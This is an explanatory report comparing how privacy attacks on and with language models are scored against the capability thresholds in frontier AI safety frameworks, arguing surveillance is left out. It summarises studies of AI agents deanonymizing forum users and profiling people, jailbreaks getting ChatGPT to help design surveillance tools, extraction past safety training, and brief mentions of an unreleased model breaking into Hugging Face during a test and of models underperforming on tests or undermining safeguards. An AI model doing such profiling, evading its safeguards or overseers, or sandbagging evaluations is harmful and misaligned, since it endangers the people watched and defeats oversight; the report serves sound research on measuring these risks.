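# From privacy attack results to capability thresholds for AI surveillance

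## How privacy attacks are scored and how frontier thresholds are set

AI can be used to learn things about people that they never chose to reveal. Privacy researchers study this danger by building attacks, running them on test data and reporting how often they succeed. Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for handling the most severe risks of those models. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them.

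Privacy attack scores and frontier capability thresholds measure different things, so readers cannot tell from a privacy paper how close a model is to a threshold. For example, a paper may report that a model correctly named the owners of two thirds of a set of anonymous accounts, while a frontier framework may require extra safeguards once a model could help a small group cause mass harm.

### Privacy attacks and their threat models

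A privacy attack is a method that recovers, infers or links information about a person who did not agree to it. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) examines several attacks that involve large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. In data extraction, the attacker gets a model to reproduce text from its training data, such as someone's email address. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record belongs to a dataset, which is serious if it holds the records of HIV patients. In attribute inference, the attacker deduces facts such as home town, job or politics from what a person writes or posts. Other researchers study deanonymization, which links a pseudonymous account or record to a real identity or to another account of the same person.

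Each attack comes with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what data and access they have, and what they want. An attacker with "black-box" access can only send a model queries and read the replies, while one with "white-box" access can inspect the model's internals. The threat model strongly affects the score. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who must pick an account's owner from two candidates will be right half the time by guessing, while picking from ten thousand requires a much stronger method. Makhlouf and colleagues complain that researchers typically study each kind of attack alone, with its own assumptions and metrics, so the scores are of little use for comparing the risks.

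### Scoring an attack on 100 accounts

Suppose a forum has 100 pseudonymous accounts, 10 of which belong to employees of a certain company, and someone wants to find those accounts. A method flags 12 accounts, 8 of which belong to employees.

- The base rate is the share of the searched population who really are targets: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- Recall is the share of the people sought whom the method correctly finds: 8 of 10, or 80%.
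- Precision is the share of the method's positive answers that are correct: 8 of 12, or 67%.
- The false positive rate is the share of people who are not targets whom the method wrongly flags: 4 of 90, or 4.4%.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that succeed, so it can't be interpreted without knowing what counts as an attempt and as a success. The rate here is 80% if each employee sought is an attempt, 67% if each flag is an attempt, and 94% if each of the 100 accounts is an attempt and any correct yes or no is a success. The last figure, usually called accuracy, includes the 86 accounts that the method correctly left unflagged. It makes the method look best, but a method that flagged nobody would still score 90%.

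Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that average accuracy cannot show whether an attack identifies anyone with confidence. They proposed reporting recall at a very low false positive rate, 0.1% or less, and found that most earlier attacks did poorly by that standard. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) notes that even when recall is low, high precision means that privacy fails for a small part of the data. A method that flagged two accounts on the forum, both correctly, would have a recall of only 20% but would fully expose two employees.

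Precision also depends on something outside the method, namely the base rate. Writing $p$ for the base rate and FPR for the false positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{recall}}{p \times \text{recall} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

If recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 4.4%, precision still depends on how many of the 100 accounts belong to employees. It is 95% with 50 employees, the 67% above with 10, and 15% with one, in which case most of the people flagged would not be employees. Researchers who test on an even mix of targets and others, a common choice for membership inference, therefore get a precision figure that is too high for a search for rare people.

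Deanonymization adds another kind of mistake because the method must name someone instead of answering yes or no. Its precision falls when it names the wrong person even though the right one is among the candidates, and also when it names someone even though the right person is not among them.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, go furthest in defining when a good score amounts to a real threat, and they set five conditions. Membership in the training data must reveal something sensitive. The attack must work on a model that has not simply memorised its training data, and that model must be good enough for someone to deploy. The attack must reach a precision of at least 95% at a base rate of 10%. It must also need no more resources than an attacker could realistically have, a test they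 take from European data protection law, which considers the means "reasonably likely" to be used. The method in the forum example would fail the precision condition unless its false positive rate fell from 4.4% to below 0.5%. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that the attacks they reviewed are weak threats in realistic conditions. They looked only at membership inference, mainly against models that sort inputs into categories, so their conclusion does not carry over to deanonymization. Even their stricter test covers only whether an attacker learns a fact about one person.

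### Attacks on people and attacks on refusals

"Attack success rate" has another meaning in AI safety, and the two are easy to confuse. In red teaming, where testers try to make a system misbehave, it is the share of attacks that produced undesirable behaviour, according to a human or automated judge. Testers usually send requests that the model should refuse, often disguised with a trick called a jailbreak, and count how often the model complies. "Compliance rate" is a clearer name for this figure.

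A compliance rate doesn't measure whether the answers are true. A model could comply with every request to identify who wrote an anonymous post and name the wrong person each time. In one of their smaller experiments, Lermen and colleagues ran an AI agent, a model that can search the web and take other steps by itself, on interviews with 33 scientists. It identified nine correctly and two wrongly, and the remaining 22 were "refusals or abstentions". The score of nine in 33 therefore reflects both the limits of the model's ability and its refusals, and an attacker who got past the refusals might do better.

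Compliance rates are hard to compare with one another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine one jailbreak that succeeds 65% of the time and another that succeeds 40% of the time. The gap shows that the first is better only if both percentages estimate the same thing, and often they do not. For example, one team may allow a single try per request while another keeps the best of many. They liken this to comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another.

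### How a framework gets from a scenario to safeguards

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, and nine of those policies used capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. Companies follow much the same sequence of steps, though the details differ.

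Setting a frontier capability threshold begins with a threat scenario, a plausible way the model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one in which a person with basic technical training uses a model's help to create a known biological weapon.

The company derives a capability threshold from the scenario. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause the harm. OpenAI has two levels, High for a model that significantly increases an existing danger and Critical for one that creates a new kind of danger. A company could instead set a limit on risk itself, as aviation regulators do when they cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls that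 the most direct approach but says that nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably for AI. A company could also base the threshold on the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Capability thresholds are a compromise between these two approaches, though the Forum concedes that they may miss how people use a system after its release. This is a real weakness for surveillance, where the danger depends heavily on who holds the model and what data they already have.

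To check whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests and can add deeper studies such as expert red teaming or laboratory trials. Each automated test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. An internal group of company leaders then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI runs its tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to see what a determined attacker could get out of it, so a compliance rate has almost no part in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google sets "alert thresholds" designed to give warning before a model reaches the critical level.

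It matters a good deal at the last stage, safeguards, where developers assess whether the model's refusals, user monitoring and access limits would stop an attacker. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical. Google's staff assess the risk that remains with safeguards in place and may consider whether other public models offer the same ability with weaker protection.

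OpenAI gave a model its Critical rating for the first time on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. It had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards. The framework behind the rating may soon change, since OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

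### Uplift and baseline

Most thresholds for misuse depend on uplift, which is how much more an actor can do with the model than without it. The baseline is the tools, staff and data the actor would otherwise use. To measure uplift, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for people working alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word presupposes an improvement, which the evidence does not always show.

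A model's measured uplift can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an investigator can identify 5 of 100 pseudonymous accounts unaided, 40 with a commercial people-search service and 45 with a language model. The model's uplift is 40 accounts if the baseline is an unaided investigator, but only 5 if the baseline is an investigator with the search service. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons uses a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google's misuse thresholds use a baseline of a world without generative AI. With either baseline, help that last year's chatbots already gave still counts as uplift.

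### One result beside one threshold

Lermen and colleagues ran their main test of AI agents on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages there. They removed the direct identifiers and gave the agent a description of each person based on their posts. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, for a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

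By comparison, a model reaches Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and expected harm rises "at severe scale" as a result. A surveillance threshold could take the same form, specifying an actor, a scenario, an uplift and an amount of harm. But Google's wording contains no numbers, so a privacy researcher testing a model against a similar threshold would not know which figure to report. Five quantities needed to link an attack result to such a threshold are missing, and most of what follows is organised around them.

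The severity of being identified depends on the person. It would do little harm to most of the 226 people, who had published their own names, but the same match could lead to prison for a dissident. OpenAI measures severe harm in deaths, grave injuries and dollars, and revealing a name doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of any of these.

The number of people affected also matters. A test on 338 people, each with a known identity to find, does not show what would happen in a search through millions of accounts, most of which belong to people the searcher isn't looking for. The forum example suggests that precision could fall substantially.

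The cost figure is also incomplete, because a few dollars covers only one run of the agent on one profile. The cost per monitored person is the full cost of keeping one person under observation for a stated time. It also includes collecting the data, repeating the search as the person posts more, and paying someone to check the answers. The checking is necessary because 25 of the 251 names were wrong and nothing marked which ones.

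Comparisons with existing tools are harder to make. Lermen and colleagues estimate that the agent does in minutes what could take a human investigator hours, but they did not measure this uplift. In other experiments, their method far outperforms an older matching algorithm. But a police force deciding whether to use a model would compare it with the officers, purchased records and legal powers the force already has.

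Lermen and colleagues call their attack "end-to-end" because it runs from an anonymous profile to an identity. A threat scenario for surveillance would cover more, from collecting the data to acting against the person. Somebody would also have to choose whom to search for, find out where that person is, and have the means and the will to act. An estimate for the whole scenario needs a success rate for every step, and the Hacker News test provides one only for identification.

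## Data leaking from a model and surveillance carried out with a model

The Hacker News test measured what an attacker can find out about strangers with a model's help. Many privacy papers instead measure whether a model leaks its training data. Researchers use the term "privacy risk" for both of these and for two other problems, so anyone setting a surveillance threshold has to specify which of the four it covers.

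Training-data leakage is the weakness that data extraction exploits. Attribute inference is a separate problem, and it works on pictures as well as text. In tool-building, a model helps someone design or program a surveillance system, which may then run without the model. In analyst work, the model itself collects material, reads it, links it to people and reports on them.

| Risk | People harmed | Attacker | What researchers measure | Does harm grow with capability? |
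|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data leakage | People whose details are in the training data | Anyone who can query the model | Share of known training passages that the model reproduces | Partly: larger models memorize more, but cleaner data reduces leakage |
| Attribute inference | Anyone who writes or posts pictures | Anyone who has the text or pictures | Share of inferred facts that are correct | Yes |
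| Tool-building | Whoever the finished system watches | Someone able to install and run the system | Share of requests that the model helps with | Probably, but counting helpful answers does not show it |
| Analyst work | Anyone in the data, up to whole populations | Someone with a supply of data and a use for the results | Facts found or people identified, in small tests | Yes, together with access to data |

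### Training-data leakage

A language model learns by predicting text, and in the process it stores some passages closely enough to repeat them. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization from extraction. A model has memorized a passage if its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) hold the passage in some form. Extraction happens when the model outputs the passage. A model may have memorized a good deal of text that nobody manages to extract.

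Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that outsiders could extract training data from a language model. They had the model produce a lot of text and used membership inference to pick out passages that probably came from its training data, according to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025). *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that they recovered hundreds of passages, some of them rare and sensitive. Carlini's group later found that memorization increases with model size, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and the amount of context in the prompt. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from a range of models. They also got around the safety training that normally stopped ChatGPT from reciting training data.

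In the usual test today, the researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a known 100-token training passage. Each passage counts as one attempt, which succeeds if the model outputs the other 50 tokens exactly. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract much longer texts from the commercial chatbots of 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The safeguards on commercial products therefore do not reliably prevent extraction. But in most of their experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, they recovered 10% or less. A famous book copied all over the web is also about the easiest thing for a model to memorize, whereas a private person's phone number may appear on only one page.

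In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) hand-checked 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in a public training set, then gave language models the text that came just before each one. The largest model tested, an older open model called Pythia-6.9b, completed 13.6% of these details exactly, and the smallest completed 2.7%. Pythia-6.9b completed about 20% of the email addresses but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers, and the rate for phone numbers showed no clear trend with model size. These figures assume an attacker who already has the preceding text, so they are probably too high for someone who starts with only a name.

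*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) started with the names of 303 ordinary residents of the European Union and checked 50 kinds of facts about them. GPT-4o was right at least 60% of the time on 11 of these, including gender, hair colour and languages. It's hard to tell how much of this is leakage, because a model that has read nothing about someone called Giulia Rossi can still guess that she is a woman who speaks Italian. The researchers recognise this problem and tried to account for it. An earlier paper, *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025), explains that models tend to lump together people who rarely appear in the training data, which limits the models' ability to reproduce unique details, and that they may invent details instead.

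As with other attacks, the rule for counting successes can change the result completely. Cooper criticises the paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that models given some extra training could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The paper counted any match of five or more consecutive words, while the accepted minimum is about 37. It also pooled matches from roughly 100 times as much generated text as the book contains. Some of those matches could be ordinary English phrases. Cooper still thinks it plausible that extra training could reveal a great deal of memorized text, but says the paper's headline figures don't establish this.

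Membership inference matters even less for surveillance. It can harm someone if the dataset is sensitive, like the HIV records mentioned earlier. But police gain very little from learning that a developer trained a chatbot on a suspect's forum post, especially if they can read the post themselves.

### Attribute inference

In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues demonstrated a different danger, that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary online comments with high accuracy. One of their examples, reproduced in *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is a comment about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn". This unusual traffic manoeuvre is associated with Melbourne, so a model can place the writer there even though the comment never names the city. A skilled investigator would notice the same clues, as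 Staab's group observed, but a model does the work far more cheaply.

A model can be used for surveillance without leaking any of its training data. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) points out that the training data limits what a model can reveal from memory. Inference isn't limited in this way, because a model can draw conclusions about someone from text written after it was trained.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) automated more of the process in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*. Their system, AutoProfiler, uses four agents: one plans the work, one fetches a user's posts, one looks for personal details in them, and one removes contradictions and duplicates from the profile as it grows. The system has no fixed list of facts to look for, so it can pick up whatever a person mentions.

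Du and colleagues first ran AutoProfiler on 250 very active Reddit users. It produced an average of 86 facts per person, and more than half of the facts were sensitive, such as health conditions or family matters. Two of the researchers read a sample of 1,000 facts and accepted every one that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, which was 98% of the sample. This result is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because people joke and lie online and the researchers had no independent record of the users' lives to check against.

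They could check more on Twitter, where they profiled 220 public figures, academics and doctoral students. Using GPT-4, the system got between 86% and 90% of the facts right, depending on the group. For the public figures, however, another copy of GPT-4, given the person's name, judged whether the facts were correct. The cleanest test used 300 invented users with known attributes. With each attribute of each user counted as an attempt, the system got 88% of locations and 95% of occupations right.

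The results on the invented users also show how much a better model helps compared with a better method. With Staab's simpler method, GPT-4 got 74% of occupations right and GPT-5 got 78%, while GPT-4 inside AutoProfiler got 95%. Changing the method helped more than changing the model on all eight attributes tested. Attribute inference therefore improves with capability, but a developer who tests only a bare model could seriously underestimate what an attacker can do with that model inside a system like AutoProfiler.

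Identifying a person from a profile takes a further step. Du and colleagues took the ten Reddit users whose profiles looked easiest to identify and searched for them using LinkedIn's filters. They narrowed each one to fewer than five candidates, and in one case to a single person.

### The argument that research overrates memorization

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that privacy researchers have focused on the wrong problems. They sorted 1,322 papers, published at eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, by the kind of incident each could help explain or prevent. Leakage of training data accounted for 48.4% of the papers, exposure of users' conversations with a chatbot for 43.6%, attribute inference for 5.8%, and leaks through AI agents for 2.0%. Only 0.2%, or about three papers, dealt with using a model to gather scattered public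 facts about someone.

A count of papers can't establish which danger is greatest. The figures also depend on the categories, since the two large ones include a lot of work on defences, such as training a model without collecting everyone's data in one place. A more substantial reason for Mireshghallah and Li's view is that memorization is a weak threat in practice. Developers train models on vast, varied collections of text and mostly pass over each item only a few times, so models seldom memorize a detail that appears once or twice. Gathering public facts, by contrast, now takes almost no expertise.

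Chen and colleagues compared what models could say about people from memory with what they could find by searching. They recruited 30 researchers who had recently published at a computer science conference and gave several models each person's name and employer. From memory, GPT-4o made about four claims per person, none of them correct. With web search, it made about eight, of which 71% were correct. Chen's team also built an agent that used GPT-4o to search repeatedly and check what it found. It produced 70 claims per person, of which 92% were correct. Human experts found 15 facts per person, all correct, and took more than three times as long.

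Refusals complicate the comparison somewhat. GPT-4o declined 10% of the requests when answering from memory and 30% inside the agent, but DeepSeek V3 never refused to answer from memory and also got nothing right. All 30 researchers had consented. Chen's team chose academics because they have unusually large public records, so the agent would probably find less about most people. Still, for these 30, the danger came almost entirely from what the model could look up.

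The evidence supports Mireshghallah and Li on the main point, at least for people who aren't famous. They make an exception for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They cite research in which fine-tuning raised memorization from 0–5% to 60–75%, which matters if the smaller dataset consists of, say, medical notes or customer messages.

### Tool-building

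None of Mireshghallah and Li's five categories covers a model that writes surveillance software for someone else. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China after their users asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights protests on social media.

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) tested how readily ChatGPT would help with surveillance. They wrote 110 requests in seven categories, including camera networks, tracking individuals, inferring private traits and writing code. Half were plain requests and half used jailbreaks. They submitted the requests on the free public website in spring 2026, read every answer themselves and counted a success whenever ChatGPT gave substantive help.

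ChatGPT helped with 40 of the 55 adversarial requests (73%) and 33 of the 55 plain ones (60%). The two sets covered different tasks, so the difference doesn't show how well the adversarial wording worked. ChatGPT helped most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance (92%) and least often with disinformation and censorship (44%). In a few cases it said it would not help and then supplied working code, usually for a narrower version of the request.

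These compliance rates measure only how often ChatGPT agreed to help. Hussain and Vincent did not build the systems it described or test whether those systems would find anyone, so an answer with a serious design flaw could count the same as one an engineer could use immediately. They did use an automated score for how specific and convincing the answers were, and the average was 38 out of 100, but a convincing answer can still be wrong.

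Refusals can also hide a model's ability. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse all 110 requests, the rate would fall to zero while the model's knowledge of surveillance stayed the same.

The study also has no baseline. Hussain and Vincent accept that much of the material is probably available in manuals and forums, and they suggest that the model helps by collecting it and adapting it to the user's situation. That is plausible, particularly for someone with little technical skill. A study could measure how much the model helps by giving the same task to people with ChatGPT and to people with only a search engine, but Hussain and Vincent leave that for future work.

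The rates are also specific to this set of requests. The researchers developed the wording by trial and error, ran each prompt once, and had one person label the answers. Two AI judges agreed with that person between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time, depending on the judge and its instructions, so the labels are reasonably reliable. But a different set of 110 requests could easily give a very different rate, as the researchers stress. The study is good evidence that a popular chatbot's safeguards often let surveillance requests through, but it gives a developer almost no information about whether the model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

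### Analyst work

Surveillance has traditionally needed many people to read messages, watch footage and decide what to follow up. Models can already do some of this work in their place. AutoProfiler and the agent that Chen and colleagues built fetch their own material, and the agents in the Hacker News study link accounts to names.

In all three studies, though, the researchers chose the targets. Real analysts often begin with a large population and an instruction such as "find the organisers". They have to decide who is worth watching, keep profiles up to date for months, and notice when two sources contradict each other. None of the studies tests these tasks.

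Harm from analyst work should grow with capability because a better model makes fewer mistakes and can work longer without supervision. This harm also depends on data more than the other three risks do. The same model is far more dangerous when used by an agency that holds phone records than when used by a hobbyist with a search engine.

### Three hard cases

The four risks can overlap. Suppose a stalker asks a chatbot for a woman's home address, and the model repeats one that it memorized from an old web page. The information came from leakage, but the harm is that the stalker can find her. The uplift is close to zero if a people-search site still lists the address, but the model may be the stalker's only source if the woman had persuaded every site to delete it. Testers can separate what a model memorized from what it can look up by running it with and without access to the web, as Chen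 and colleagues did.

An assistant that stores its users' conversations is harder to classify because at first it fits none of the four. Mireshghallah and Li describe how users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, unknowingly made more than 370,000 conversations searchable online by pressing a share button. They also describe an unprotected DeepSeek database that exposed chat histories. Neither incident depended on what the model could do, and ordinary data security would have prevented both.

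The same conversations can later contribute to the other risks. If the company trains a new model on them, that model may leak them. Staufer and Morehouse note that the "memory" settings in chatbots let users delete what the assistant has stored, but don't affect what the underlying model learned in training. If a government obtains the conversations and has a model read them for signs of dissent, the model is doing an analyst's work. And if the assistant is an agent with access to email and files, an outsider may be able to trick it into passing them on. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of such agents, found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy.

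The last case is the Hacker News result itself. The users' posts may have been in the model's training data, so some of what looks like inference could be memorization. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models have trained on Hacker News and Reddit but not on LinkedIn profiles. They found that the attacks worked considerably better when the model used more reasoning effort. This is only moderate evidence that memorization isn't the whole explanation, since extra reasoning could also help a model use what it has memorized.

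Lermen and colleagues add that the distinction makes little difference to the victims, who are identified either way. That is true for people on platforms that developers already use for training, but the distinction matters more for predicting how well future attacks will work. If the method relied heavily on the model's memory, it should do worse on new accounts and private forums. Testing it only on accounts opened after the model's training ended would show whether it does. Du and colleagues had the same problem in one of their Twitter tests. GPT-4 named 92% of the public figures from their profiles, but the researchers had told it that the targets were famous and had deliberately let it use what it remembered about them.

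### Which risks a surveillance threshold should cover

A surveillance threshold should centre on analyst work, because a model that can do it could remove the main practical limit on watching large numbers of people, which is the amount of human attention required. Attribute inference and deanonymization should count as parts of that work, since an analyst that can't tell who wrote something is of limited use. But a good score on either one alone shouldn't trigger the threshold, because mass surveillance requires far more than inferring that a stranger lives in Melbourne.

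Tool-building should count when a model lets someone build a working system that they could not otherwise have built or bought. Evaluators would need to run the system on volunteers or invented people and compare it with existing products.

Leakage is the most doubtful candidate, though there is a serious case for including it. Larger models memorize more, and Ahmed and colleagues showed that commercial safeguards can fail. A model may preserve details that people have since removed from the web, and once a developer releases the weights, nobody can take them back. European law may also treat the model itself as a store of personal data. Staufer argues that a memorized fact about an identifiable person counts as personal data if someone could retrieve it by reasonably likely means. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024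 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, according to PPC Land's *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think* (2026).

These are good reasons to regulate leakage, but a capability threshold is a poor way to do it. A small, weak model can leak a medical record if its developer trained it on medical records, so waiting until models reach some level of capability would mean acting too late. The main remedy, cleaning the training data, is as useful for weak models as for strong ones. Chen's experiment also suggests that the details a general-purpose model has memorized about most people are few and unreliable.

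The threshold can still account for leakage that contributes to surveillance. Evaluators should test the model with its memorized data intact and count a person as found whether the decisive fact came from that data, inference or a search. They should also run a separate test on people who are absent from the training data, to see how much of the result carries over to them. A model fine-tuned on police files or private messages would need its own assessment, because it may have memorized information that an investigator wants and could not get elsewhere.

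## Why frontier safety frameworks leave surveillance out

None of the leading developers has a capability threshold for surveillance. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each assess new models against a short list of dangers. A model that could do the work of a thousand police analysts would not reach any of their thresholds for that reason alone.

The lists appear in Google's framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and two OpenAI documents. The *Preparedness Framework* sets out OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union.

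| Framework | Dangers covered |
|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
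| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Meta, version 2 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |

Surveillance skills can still affect an assessment indirectly. The abilities Meta looks for under cybersecurity include writing personalised phishing messages on a huge scale, and one of its scenarios involves choosing scam victims automatically. A model good at profiling strangers would probably do better at both. But the assessment would cover profiling only as an aid to fraud, and not its use by a secret police force.

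Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, compared OpenAI's framework with 24 kinds of AI risk drawn from the research literature. They found that OpenAI prioritises evaluating only some of the risks in three of these kinds. The remaining kinds include surveillance at scale, the loss of privacy through leaks or correct inferences, and the centralisation of power. OpenAI's staff may evaluate these, but the framework doesn't require it. Covering so few of the 24 kinds isn't much of a criticism by itself, since a policy for extreme dangers should leave out things like toxic content. The omission of surveillance is harder to explain, because governments have used it to help commit some very large crimes.

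Developers have had many chances to add surveillance to their frameworks. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its policy between February and May, and a fifth followed in July. The changes it describes concern topics such as outside review and the threshold for new biological weapons. OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to surveillance for rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reports that the company said the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Astra had come close to the Critical level for cyberattacks, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

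OpenAI's later publications continue in that direction. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, calls for a structured safety argument before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and mentions a framework in progress to codify the practice. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, is organised around containing models during research, monitoring them inside the company and protecting against misuse after release. Protection against misuse could cover surveillance, but a company needs to decide that surveillance is a severe risk before it tests for it.

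### What European law requires

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same four categories, and Google's four domains are nearly identical.

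A different part of the Code requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the mandatory four, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Its examples include privacy, the protection of personal data, and concentration of power. A company therefore has to consider surveillance, but it can decide that its model doesn't create a systemic risk of that kind, which it can't do for the mandatory four.

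This lets European regulators ask a signatory how it considered the risk of surveillance and why it set that risk aside, without changing the law. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on fundamental rights that can spread at scale, and mass surveillance fits that definition fairly well.

Another, less flattering explanation for the similar lists is that companies keep to dangers someone has already named. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company that searches widely in private would still score badly, and several frameworks have changed since. Surveillance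 is already a known risk, but a company without a process for adding dangers will still tend to keep the list it started with.

Companies' early choices also influenced legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. An omission from a 2023 framework could therefore carry over into a 2025 law, which companies then follow when they revise their frameworks.

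### Surveillance against OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI gives the fullest account of any developer of how it chooses which risks to track. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI explains that persuasion does not meet these criteria, but it gives no such explanation for surveillance. The argument that surveillance fails them is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one to test.

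A plausible risk needs a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI makes possible. Such a pathway is easy to describe for surveillance. A security service could have a model read a whole city's messages, identify protest organisers and pass their names to the police, who imprison or kill them. Governments have done all of this on a smaller scale.

OpenAI defines severe harm by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so whether surveillance qualifies depends on what it leads to. If a government kills or tortures thousands of the people it finds, the harm would meet the definition. Frightening millions into silence might not, even though many people would consider that a catastrophe.

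Measurement is a bigger problem. OpenAI wants evaluations that closely track the potential for harm, and the privacy tests described so far don't, because they cover single steps. But OpenAI has faced a similar difficulty with nuclear and radiological threats, since it accepts that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It still kept those threats as a "Research Category", its term for dangers that need more work before it can track them.

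Surveillance can meet OpenAI's "net new" criterion even though states spied on their citizens long before language models. An outcome counts as new if nobody could achieve it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with the tools available in, for example, 2021. East Germany kept paper files on millions of people, but it needed a huge staff to do so. A model that let a small police force do the same work would qualify on both cost and actor. A wealthy state that already has the analysts, spyware and purchased data would gain less, so whether a model meets the criterion could depend on which government uses it.

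The case for leaving surveillance out is strongest on the last criterion. Surveillance usually builds up over years, and a court or a new government can close a programme and delete its files. The best reply is that some of the damage is permanent. Nobody can bring back an executed dissident, and a government that finds its opponents early may remove the people who would have ended the programme. This argument is speculative, but so is part of OpenAI's reason for tracking AI self-improvement. OpenAI calls it "potentially irremediable" because faster progress could have consequences that are hard to predict.

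OpenAI can therefore defend not tracking surveillance alongside biological weapons, mainly because no adequate test exists. It's much harder to defend leaving it out of the Research Categories, which are meant for capabilities that fail the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm. For each of these categories, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, improve measurement and publish summaries where it can, and surveillance needs all three. Of the five current Research Categories, only nuclear and radiological threats concern a particular kind of weapon or misuse. The other four are about a model acting on its own, copying itself, underperforming on tests or undermining safeguards.

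### Slow harm spread across many people

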